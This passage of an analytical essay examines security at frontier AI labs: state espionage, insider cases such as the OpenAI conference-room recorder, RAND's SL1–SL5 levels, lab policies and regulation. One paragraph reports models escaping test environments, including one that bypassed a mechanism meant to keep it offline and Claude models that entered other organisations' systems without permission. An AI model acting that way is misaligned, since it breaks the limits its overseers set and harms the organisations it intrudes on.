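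It is also unclear whether the handlers wanted to frighten anyone. Prosecutors call the case a "state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). But D'iu also allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés, which suggests an interest in secrets. A list of someone's weaknesses is also useful for recruiting or blackmailing them. A spy who wanted secrets, a recruit or blackmail material would prefer that the woman never noticed him, so the chase may have been either intimidation or incompetent surveillance.

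The two look much the same to an employer at first. Palantir's security cameras had recorded D'iu's rented car outside the office on the days before the chase, and the footage may show him trying to follow two other employees. A lab that encourages staff to report such incidents and compares the reports with its footage might notice the pattern before someone has to call the police.

A lab that helped one side in a war could provoke the same hostility as Palantir, which doesn't develop frontier models. The threat to the lab would then depend as much on its customers as on its technology, and attackers might target staff who had nothing to do with the military contract.

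### Allies and other states

China and Russia dominate the public cases partly because American prosecutors bring most of them. North Korea places workers in technology companies under false identities, largely to collect their wages. Iran attacked data centres but showed no sign of wanting the data in them.

Allies spy on each other's companies too. Robert Gates, a former CIA director and US defence secretary, said in 2014 that France probably came second to China in stealing American technology. Documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had targeted Brazil's state oil company, Petrobras, and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American officials replied that they don't steal trade secrets to help American businesses, but the targets couldn't verify this. A European or Chinese lab that plans its security around leading cyber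 powers would have to include the United States.

An ally has less reason than an adversary to destroy a lab's work, particularly if its own economy depends on the lab's models. But it has plenty of reason to want to know what the lab is developing, and to fear that another government might cut off its access to the models. It can get some of this information by asking. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models by agreement with the labs, which is cheaper than spying and won't cause a diplomatic row.

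A lab that trains or runs models abroad depends on the host government for electricity, permits and police protection, and the host's officials may have a legal right to enter the building. RAND usually assumes that the attacker is foreign and wants to stay hidden, which may not be true of a host government.

### What a lab's own government may want

A lab's own government can have all four aims, and it has legal powers that no foreign state has. It may want the lab's best model for its military, or want to keep that model from foreign customers. It has a legitimate interest in knowing about dangerous capabilities before anyone else. It can also pressure the lab through contracts and regulation.

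Anthropic faced some of this pressure in early 2026. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to yield, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect the military from untrustworthy suppliers. Anthropic challenged the label in court. None of the security measures in RAND's framework addresses this kind of dispute, because the government was openly demanding different terms for a product it already used.

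A government may also have reasons not to protect a company. Nvidia said in October it was confident that if the US government thought anyone was a threat to American industry, "it would let us know". According to the Times, Trump had learned of the intelligence about the Megaspeed executive roughly a year earlier and chosen not to act because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales and trade relations with China. The agencies were also still watching her, and warning Huang might have exposed the surveillance.

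Other companies have had similar frustrations. US military investigators say they help businesses guard against foreign spies, but some executives find the help one-sided, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*. A lab that relies on the government to identify dangerous contacts may not be warned until it suits the government to share what it knows.

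## Threats from a lab's own staff

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to a lab will steal, leak or sabotage its work, willingly or under pressure. A state that wants a lab's secrets can get them more easily through someone who already works there, because that person has a badge, a password and colleagues who will answer questions. Staff can also harm a lab without a foreign government's involvement, whether for money, by accident, or because they think the lab is doing something wrong.

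### Five kinds of insider

Insiders differ in why they act and in when they start:

- A planted applicant takes the job in order to spy or sabotage. A false applicant lies about who they are, and may want only the salary.
- A bribed or coerced employee joins honestly, and a state or a criminal recruits them later.
- A thief who acts for gain hopes to sell what they take, or to use it to start a company or get a better job.
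- A careless talker means no harm but gives away a secret at a party or in the wrong chat channel.
- An employee who acts from conscience believes that the lab is endangering people, and breaks its rules to warn outsiders or stop the work.

One insider can fit several descriptions. Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer, wanted to build his own company and also sought government support in China.

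The clearest public example of employees working for a state comes from the social media company Twitter. Two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Their jobs gave them access to accounts they had no authority to open. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The case against him included payments from a Saudi official and false documents he gave the FBI to explain them.

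### Applicants under false identities

Shortly before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted the company and that it expected more of them. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Both warnings are in the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes.

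Companies use these filings to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. A warning about future pressure on staff is therefore weak evidence that any has occurred. The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes past events, and shareholders can sue a company that misreports them. But it includes no numbers, and it doesn't identify the applicants or reveal whether Anthropic hired any.

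Many applicants who use false identities may only want wages, as most of the North Korean workers in technology companies seem to. They are still a problem for a lab because, once hired, they have the same access as anyone else in the job, and the lab doesn't know who they are or whom they answer to.

A planted applicant may be harder to catch, because a state can ask a talented researcher with a real degree to apply under their own name, and an identity check would find nothing wrong. RAND's experts rated planting a candidate as highly feasible for a leading state.

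### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him.

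Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises their evidence. Before anyone found the recorder, he allegedly used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars. Security cameras recorded him on several dates near the conference room, which he was not authorised to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

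A chatbot account linked to his wife had also sent questions about building an audio recorder, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. Some of the questions allegedly included the unique hardware address of the device OpenAI found, which would tie the account to the device but not prove who was typing. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison.

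Some news reports state that cameras filmed Alfozan planting the recorder on 5 October, but according to the complaint, OpenAI had found it several days earlier.

Much of the argument in court has been about Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that on 19 October Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would fail to appear and ordered him held without bail. Prosecutors cited WhatsApp messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family allegedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes one from May: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement. He had planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October, on one-way tickets that the Saudi government had allegedly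 booked. After his arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November and granted Alfozan release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He pays half of the bond himself and three old friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

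His lawyers had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports both positions and quotes his lawyer David Rizk as looking forward to "defending the case".

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail. Investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, and AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one recording allegedly involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee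 who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). His lawyer said he was obeying the conditions of his release and wouldn't flee. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

Prosecutors have not publicly shown that Saudi Arabia asked for any recordings, paid for them or received them. The alleged messages and tickets show that Saudi officials wanted Alfozan to come home and were willing to spend money on it. That is consistent with a state running a spy, but also with a government recruiting a skilled citizen who, if the charge is true, was gathering material on his own initiative. In the Twitter case, prosecutors could point to both payments and a delivery of information. They have described neither here. The charge doesn't depend on a foreign link, so a jury could convict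 Alfozan without deciding whether he was working for Saudi Arabia.

If the allegation about dozens of recordings is true, OpenAI found the device within about two days but probably missed earlier eavesdropping, because few executive conference rooms host dozens of meetings in two days.

### Leaking or whistleblowing?

OpenAI had a very different case at almost the same time. On 1 October it confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

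Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them over a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

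Both sides could be right, because a researcher can break a clear policy to reveal a real danger. Neither proof that the three broke the rules nor proof that they had a good motive would settle whether they were right to do so.

The security case for OpenAI's position is strong even if the researchers were sincere. A lab can't protect its secrets if each employee decides which ones to share. A small non-profit is also likely to have weaker security than the lab, so a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to steal the information there. And a spy caught sending out documents could claim to have been worried about safety.

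If only the company decides what outsiders may learn, the public might hear about a danger only when the company finds it convenient. An employee who complains internally may have to complain to the people who made the decision. Safety researchers are the most likely to notice a problem, because finding problems is their job.

What an employee shared, and with whom, matters more than whether the act is called whistleblowing or leaking. If a tester finds that a model gives dangerous help with weapons, her managers ignore the result, and she sends it to a regulator, almost anyone would call that whistleblowing. If she sends an unpublished training recipe to a friend at another company, that is a leak, however worried she is. Giving information to an outside safety organisation falls somewhere in between, and the judgment depends on whether the information was needed to explain the danger.

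The law may not protect every disclosure that is ethically justified. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff at frontier labs who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. A researcher who goes to an outside non-profit instead may have no protection under that law, even if the danger is real.

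### Would a disillusioned researcher turn to sabotage?

Research on terrorism has raised the possibility that a disillusioned AI researcher might sabotage a lab's work instead of leaking its secrets. Nobody has publicly reported such a case. The argument is that some researchers could suffer moral injury, the distress of taking part in something they believe to be wrong, and that they already have the access and skill to do serious damage. (Workers who lose their jobs to automation are a separate group with different motives.)

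Some insiders could plausibly have a motive to do more than leak. Some people in AI research believe the technology could cause human extinction. If one of them concluded that neither the lab nor the government would listen, leaking might seem pointless. Political violence has historically been more likely when people saw a serious harm and no legitimate way to stop it.

But a researcher has more ways to object than most people with a grievance. She can resign, find another well-paid job, and talk to journalists or legislators. OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information, not of damaging anything. Someone who fears dangerous AI also has reasons to avoid sabotage. Tampering with a model could make it less safe, and delaying one lab might let a more reckless one take the lead. Covert sabotage also wouldn't persuade anyone, because it works only while people mistake it for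 an accident.

Access is a weaker reason to expect sabotage. It makes an attack more damaging, but it also makes leaking easier, so it doesn't explain why a researcher would choose sabotage over leaking. One employee could ruin an experiment or delay a training run, but stopping a lab for long would probably take repeated acts, each with a risk of discovery. Subtler sabotage seems more plausible to me than destroying a model. For example, a safety tester might exaggerate a dangerous result to delay a release.

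The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Suppose 5,000 people have had enough access for four years, which makes 20,000 person-years. If the true rate were three cases over that period, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5 percent (e^−3). A clean record therefore can't comfortably rule out a rate that high, and it is even weaker evidence if some sabotage looks like a failed experiment.

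Labs can give employees less reason to leak or sabotage by showing them that someone with authority will investigate their concerns. A lab that punishes every unauthorised disclosure and offers no credible way to raise concerns may reduce leaks but make sabotage, though rare, slightly more likely.

### Vetting, access limits and monitoring

Labs can defend against insiders mainly by checking people before hiring them, limiting what each person can access, and watching for suspicious behaviour. None of these defences works well against every kind of insider.

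| Insider | Vetting | Access limits | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or planted applicant | Good against false identities, poor against genuine ones | Keep a new hire away from the main secrets | May show interest in unrelated projects |
| Bribed or coerced employee | Only repeat checks help, because the recruitment comes later | A two-person rule means the attacker needs a second recruit | May show unusual copying or working hours |
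| Thief who acts for gain | Little help if the person has a clean record | Reduce what one person can take | Good against bulk copying |
| Careless talker | Almost no help | Leave the person with fewer secrets to let slip | Almost no help outside work |
| Employee acting from conscience | No help, unless the lab screens for opinions | Also limit who can notice a danger | Can detect copying but not judge the reason |

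Labs have become stricter about physical access. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Both measures mean fewer people can overhear conversations, which compartmentalising documents alone doesn't achieve.

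*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after Alfozan's arrest. That is reasonable, but the effect depends on the type of control. Limiting which files Alfozan could open wouldn't have prevented the use of a microphone. He already had no authority to use the conference room, so a stricter rule about who may enter would have achieved little without a lock to enforce it.

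Because few employees steal secrets, even accurate monitoring software can flag many more innocent people than thieves. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are stealing secrets, and its software correctly flags 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag four or five thieves and about 50 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged will have done nothing wrong. The lab can still use an alert as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof of theft.

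### The cost in trust and fairness

Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. A frontier lab may well need such a team. But if employees see it as hostile, they may stop reporting their own mistakes, and careless leaks will go unnoticed for longer.

Distrust could do the most damage when an employee is being blackmailed. She may be able to stop the blackmail by telling her employer, who can bring in the police and move her away from sensitive work for a while. If she expects to lose her job for telling them, she has to hide the blackmail as well, which gives the blackmailer more power over her. A lab therefore has a security reason, as well as a humane one, to help employees who report debts, threats or approaches from strangers.

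Nationality is a poor guide to which employees are a threat. Abouammo, for example, was an American citizen. Nationality still matters somewhat, because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control or appeal to a person's patriotism. But if a lab employs 200 people from one country and that country's intelligence service has recruited one of them, treating them all as suspects wrongs the other 199. It also gives the service a reason to recruit someone of another nationality.

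US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that legally require a security clearance. But labs can't ignore citizenship, because export rules may require a licence before they share certain technology with foreign nationals. Frontier labs also depend on researchers from many countries, who may take their skills to a rival if they expect to be treated as spies.

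A fairer approach is to ask everyone, including citizens, the same questions about foreign-government contacts, debts and relatives who might be under pressure. A determined spy would lie, but if the lab can prove the lie, it has grounds to act before anything is stolen. If the allegations about the royal's messages are true, Alfozan would have had to either disclose the contact or conceal it under such a rule.

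## How well labs are protected, and whether they should aim for the highest level

Labs don't announce which of RAND's security levels they have reached, so the public has only estimates from people who have worked with them. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier labs between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some labs were much further behind. Fifteen months earlier, in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) had also guessed SL2 to SL3. He had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when the team was two people working part-time. By the time of his talk, it had grown to a few dozen.

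The two estimates are almost the same, despite the hiring. Either the labs made little progress in those fifteen months, or the estimates are too rough to show it. Both estimates may also be too high. Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmarks don't allow at SL2 or above. RAND rates a lab by its weakest point, so a lab where this happened was at SL1, even if its data centre was well secured.

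### What has changed since

The most detailed public account of one lab's weaknesses is AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

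They mainly complained that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and confusing structure may once have protected it a little, but an AI agent can now search it. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain the model weights. Both accounts can be true, because the complaints are mostly about research ideas, and OpenAI might guard its weights at SL3 while its ideas are much easier to steal.

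In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a Reuters source. Labs have also been hiring investigators. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that the data company Revelio Labs counted 33 insider-threat recruitments at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for three years' experience for an insider-threat job and offered at most $275,000. It now asks for eight years and a US security clearance for a senior post, with a base salary of up to $500,000.

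Constantin, citing the Financial Times, adds that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic, whose national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk.

All this shows that labs are spending more, but it is weak evidence of the security level they have reached. Huxiu also reports a test in which it took 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting notes and pay information through an outside company's system, so a lab with excellent investigators can still be exposed by a careless supplier.

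Tests of the labs' own models also provide some evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web (Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Labs probably guard test environments less carefully than stored weights, but SL5 depends on isolation that holds against a leading state, and in these cases isolation failed to contain models the labs were testing themselves.

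### What the labs have promised in writing

Several labs have published safety policies that name the attackers they plan for. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a new model. The standard covers criminal groups but excludes states that specifically target the company. It also excludes insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process weights. The measures included an early version of a limit on outgoing data, which is the idea behind the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap. In August 2025 xAI claimed to be protected against motivated attackers who don't work for a state.

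Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels and recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 at that stage. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger controls for models it rates "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate controls, but the framework doesn't tie these controls to a RAND level.

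A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It gave SL5 as an example of something one company couldn't achieve by itself.

### What governments require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all cover security, but none clearly requires protection against attacks by a leading nation-state.

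| Measure | Status | Security clause |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | The version passed in June 2025 required reasonable protections, including against "sophisticated actors"; agreed amendments bring the law closer to California's |
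| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Labs must state which attackers they aim to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Controls and audits for models; no reported term on theft |

SB 53 lets a lab choose its own standard and requires the lab to meet it. A lab that promised SL2 and met it would apparently comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the cost of a secure data centre.

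The EU code is more demanding because it sets a minimum range of attackers to defend against, roughly those that SL3 should stop. Labs are also expected to consider any other attackers they anticipate, and a lab that warns investors about state-backed actors would find it hard to leave states out. The code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet that requirement.

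The rules on reporting differ even more. Under SB 53, a lab must report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a lab might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

Executive Order 14409, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". A statement of policy doesn't oblige a lab to do anything. The order's first deadlines applied to the agencies that protect the government's own national security and military systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

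On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. The controls concern what a model can do and whether it hacks other systems, so they could help against a misbehaving model, but the reported terms don't address theft of model weights. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves".

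The 2023 White House commitments at least mentioned unreleased weights. On theft, the 2026 accord appears to ask for less.

### The case for SL5

No law requires SL5 and no lab has it, so somebody has to argue that it is worth the trouble. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Leading states will try to steal frontier models.
2. A successful theft would do grave harm.
3. Labs can achieve SL5 at a bearable cost.
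4. Labs won't pay for it without help.

The first three premises give a reason to build SL5, and the fourth gives a reason for governments to get involved. If the fourth were false, labs would build SL5 on their own and governments could mostly leave them alone.

### Will leading states try to steal the models?

States have stolen technology of comparable value. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion to develop. Chinese attackers took many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards from there. In 2024 he thought it likely that states had already stolen some model weights, but he offered no direct evidence, and no such case is public.

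The comparison is imperfect because a fighter design stays useful for decades, while a model may be out of date within a year. Companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. If these trail the best secret models by six months, and a state needs two months to steal a model and get it running, the theft gives the state a four-month advantage over anyone with an internet connection. RAND's OC5 attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion, enough for five training runs at the reported cost of Gemini Ultra, so a state might do better to train its own model.

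This is a good argument against an expensive operation to steal a single model. But a state with lasting access to a lab can take each new model as it appears and never fall behind. It can also take research ideas, which stay valuable for longer than models do. And a state that can't buy enough chips can't spend its billion dollars on training runs instead.

Thiergart argues instead that a rival that has caught up still has a reason to sabotage. She expects that once AI systems do most AI research, progress will be so fast that a lab set back by a few weeks or months might never recover. If the two sides are level, I find this more persuasive than the argument from theft, but it supports different defences. The cap on outgoing data doesn't help against sabotage, and labs can't restrict incoming data nearly as tightly because training needs so much of it.

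An attempt to copy a lab's weights that was traced to a specific attacker would largely settle the matter. Intelligence agencies may already know of one, and could publish a count of attempts without revealing how they detected them. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that there have been none, since according to Ladish, most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appear in public reports of attacks.

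### How much harm would a theft do?

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Ladish's research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Better safety training wouldn't prevent this, because whoever has the weights can train the model further. A thief is also likely to be less careful than the lab. If a developer's safety plan relies on slow testing and close monitoring, a government that stole the model because it was desperate to catch up may well skip both.

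Open-weight models weaken this premise as well. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in six months, theft only brings the harm forward. That delay could still be valuable, because a lab whose model finds thousands of software flaws could get them fixed before attackers had a similar model. But a secret model no better than an open-weight one isn't worth guarding, and the EU code accordingly exempts such models from its security commitment.

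The harm from a theft also depends on who steals the model. A leading intelligence service has its own reasons to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and will probably guard what it steals, while a criminal gang might sell copies. If the main fear is a home-made biological weapon, SL3 or SL4 may prevent most of the harm, because those levels stop the thieves most likely to spread the model. The added benefit of SL5 is mainly that it keeps the model from a rival government. The value of that depends on what the rival would do with the model, which people can disagree about even when they agree about the technology.

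Testers could resolve part of this dispute by removing a frontier model's safeguards in a secure setting and measuring how much more it helps with dangerous tasks than the best free model does. If the difference is small and lasts only a few months, SL5 is hard to justify on grounds of misuse. No similar experiment exists for the effect on the balance of power.

### Can labs achieve SL5 at a bearable cost?

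Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. They may be right that a leading state would eventually succeed against any one target, but SL5 can still be worth having because states can mount very few operations on that scale.

This example uses RAND's maximum budgets and invented odds. If a routine state operation costs $10 million and succeeds 90 percent of the time, each success costs about $11 million. If SL5 forces the state to spend $1 billion for a 30 percent chance of success, each success costs about $3.3 billion, or 300 times as much. The state would also have to give up another top-priority operation. Thiergart makes a similar case for imperfect protection against AI models. She doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

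Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he stressed that this wasn't a careful estimate. That would be on top of research and development, which RAND's interim report suggested could last five years.

Suppose he is right, and a lab gives up a third of its computing power for security. It then needs algorithms 1.5 times as efficient to make up the loss. If algorithms improve threefold per year, that takes ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 = 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. At sixfold per year, it takes less than three months. The lab would stay that far behind an equally rich rival that spent nothing on security, but it wouldn't fall further behind for this reason alone. A four-month delay is a serious disadvantage in a close race, but accepting it isn't absurd if the alternative is that a foreign state gets every model immediately.

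The calculation doesn't include lost productivity. Thiergart warned in 2025 that government-style compartmentalisation would slow labs down too much, that clearances take too long, and that leading engineers won't move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Many of these engineers aren't US citizens and couldn't easily be replaced. She wants labs to adapt government methods where they can and otherwise invent new ones.

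Even vetting creates a security risk. Chinese hackers once stole 22 million US government personnel records, including clearance-form answers about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Under the SL5 draft, labs would collect much the same information from their own staff. If a lab stores it badly, attackers could steal it and use it to blackmail employees.

Stricter security may hurt safety research more than most other work. Many safety researchers run experiments on models, such as training them in a new way or testing whether a monitor catches their bad behaviour. They need access to the latest model, and every person or experiment with access gives a thief another possible way to steal it. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings also produce a lot of data that an enclave might not let out. Outside testing is harder still. Stricter rules would also lead to more disputes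 like the one over the three staff OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with an outside group.

A lab could reduce the damage that tight security does to safety research by giving safety teams priority for space and computing power inside the secure site, and by bringing in outside testers. That would cost money and make the testers somewhat less independent. But giving up security to help safety research would be odd, because someone who stole a model might not apply the results of that research.

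Of the four premises, this is the easiest to test. The US government could build the pilot sites that Nevo proposes and have its agencies attack them. A lab could also move a few research teams into one of the sites and compare their output with that of similar teams outside. A quick break-in would show that a site couldn't withstand a real operation lasting years, though one failed attack wouldn't prove that it could. The comparison would measure how much the security reduces output, which Ladish could only guess.

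### Would labs pay for it themselves?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The five people who spoke to Reuters described similar priorities. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

Nevo points out that a lab suffers only part of the damage from a theft. As a hypothetical example, suppose SL5 costs a lab an additional $10 billion and cuts the chance of a disastrous theft by 40 percentage points. If the lab itself would lose $15 billion from the theft, the protection is worth $6 billion to the lab, which is less than it costs, so the lab won't buy it. If everyone together would lose $50 billion, the protection is worth $20 billion to society, twice what it costs.

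However, labs have started to spend much more on security since these arguments were first made. No regulator ordered OpenAI to reassign engineers or Anthropic to use investigators. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who would lose a lot if a theft became known, and OpenAI plans to list its shares too. But Reuters notes that extra security could delay products and complicate such listings, so shareholders may push for more security or for less. Most of the new spending goes to insider threats and access controls, which belong to SL3, so it is weak evidence that labs would pay for the shielded buildings and special chips of SL5.

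Thiergart suggests help other than money, such as offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given security level. A legal requirement could also work, because a lab loses less by spending on security if its competitors have to do the same, but it wouldn't bind foreign competitors. Labs also can't buy some of what SL5 needs, such as restricted government technology.

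The premise would be false if a lab built an SL5 site with its own money. A large order for tamper-resistant accelerators would be an earlier sign that a lab was doing so. For now, labs could help outsiders judge by publishing the share of their budgets spent on security.

### Could better security make things worse?

Even if all four premises are true, SL5 could still be a mistake. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Each improvement in security moves the world a little towards the second case.

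The post notes that this theory predicts little investment at current levels of security, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. This is probably because investors expect to make money from customers, and a foreign intelligence service that stole a model wouldn't compete to sell subscriptions to American companies. Theft by states therefore does little to reduce a lab's profits, so preventing it should do little to increase investment. The theory is stronger for governments, which may care more about dominance than revenue, and it would apply particularly to a state-funded project. It resembles the argument that rivals keep the peace by being able to sabotage one another.

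Security might also slow a race. A lab that fears losing its model next month has little reason to spend three months testing it, since the thief could use it in the meantime. A lab confident of keeping a six-month lead could use some of that time for safety work, though DePue's account of the industry gives reason to doubt that it would. The post also sets aside misuse by criminals and terrorists, and its author accepts that the case for more security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

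The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer. An SL5 site would keep out foreign spies, but also journalists, most regulators and most of the lab's own employees. If the models inside were doing the lab's research, a few executives and officials could control a very capable system that almost nobody else knew about. A theft would end their exclusive control, but relying on one would be reckless because the public can't choose who steals the model.

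A better remedy is to let in trusted inspectors, who could examine what a model is being used for without taking the weights or the training recipe. The White House accord already calls for an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but their job is to check controls on the models. That job would also have to cover the people who give the models their instructions, and those people would have to be unable to dismiss the auditor.

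## How opposition to AI turns into violence, and how rarely

RAND's security levels cover theft, so they have little bearing on someone who attacks a lab's staff or buildings because he thinks AI endangers the world. Within five days in April 2026, there were attacks in Indianapolis, France, Italy and San Francisco that seemed to come from hostility to AI or to technology in general.

A grievance is a belief that somebody has wronged, or is about to wrong, you or people you care about. Even a mistaken belief can be strongly felt. Most people with a grievance complain, vote, protest or do nothing. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinion (thinking that violence is justified) from radical action (committing violence or helping someone else commit it).

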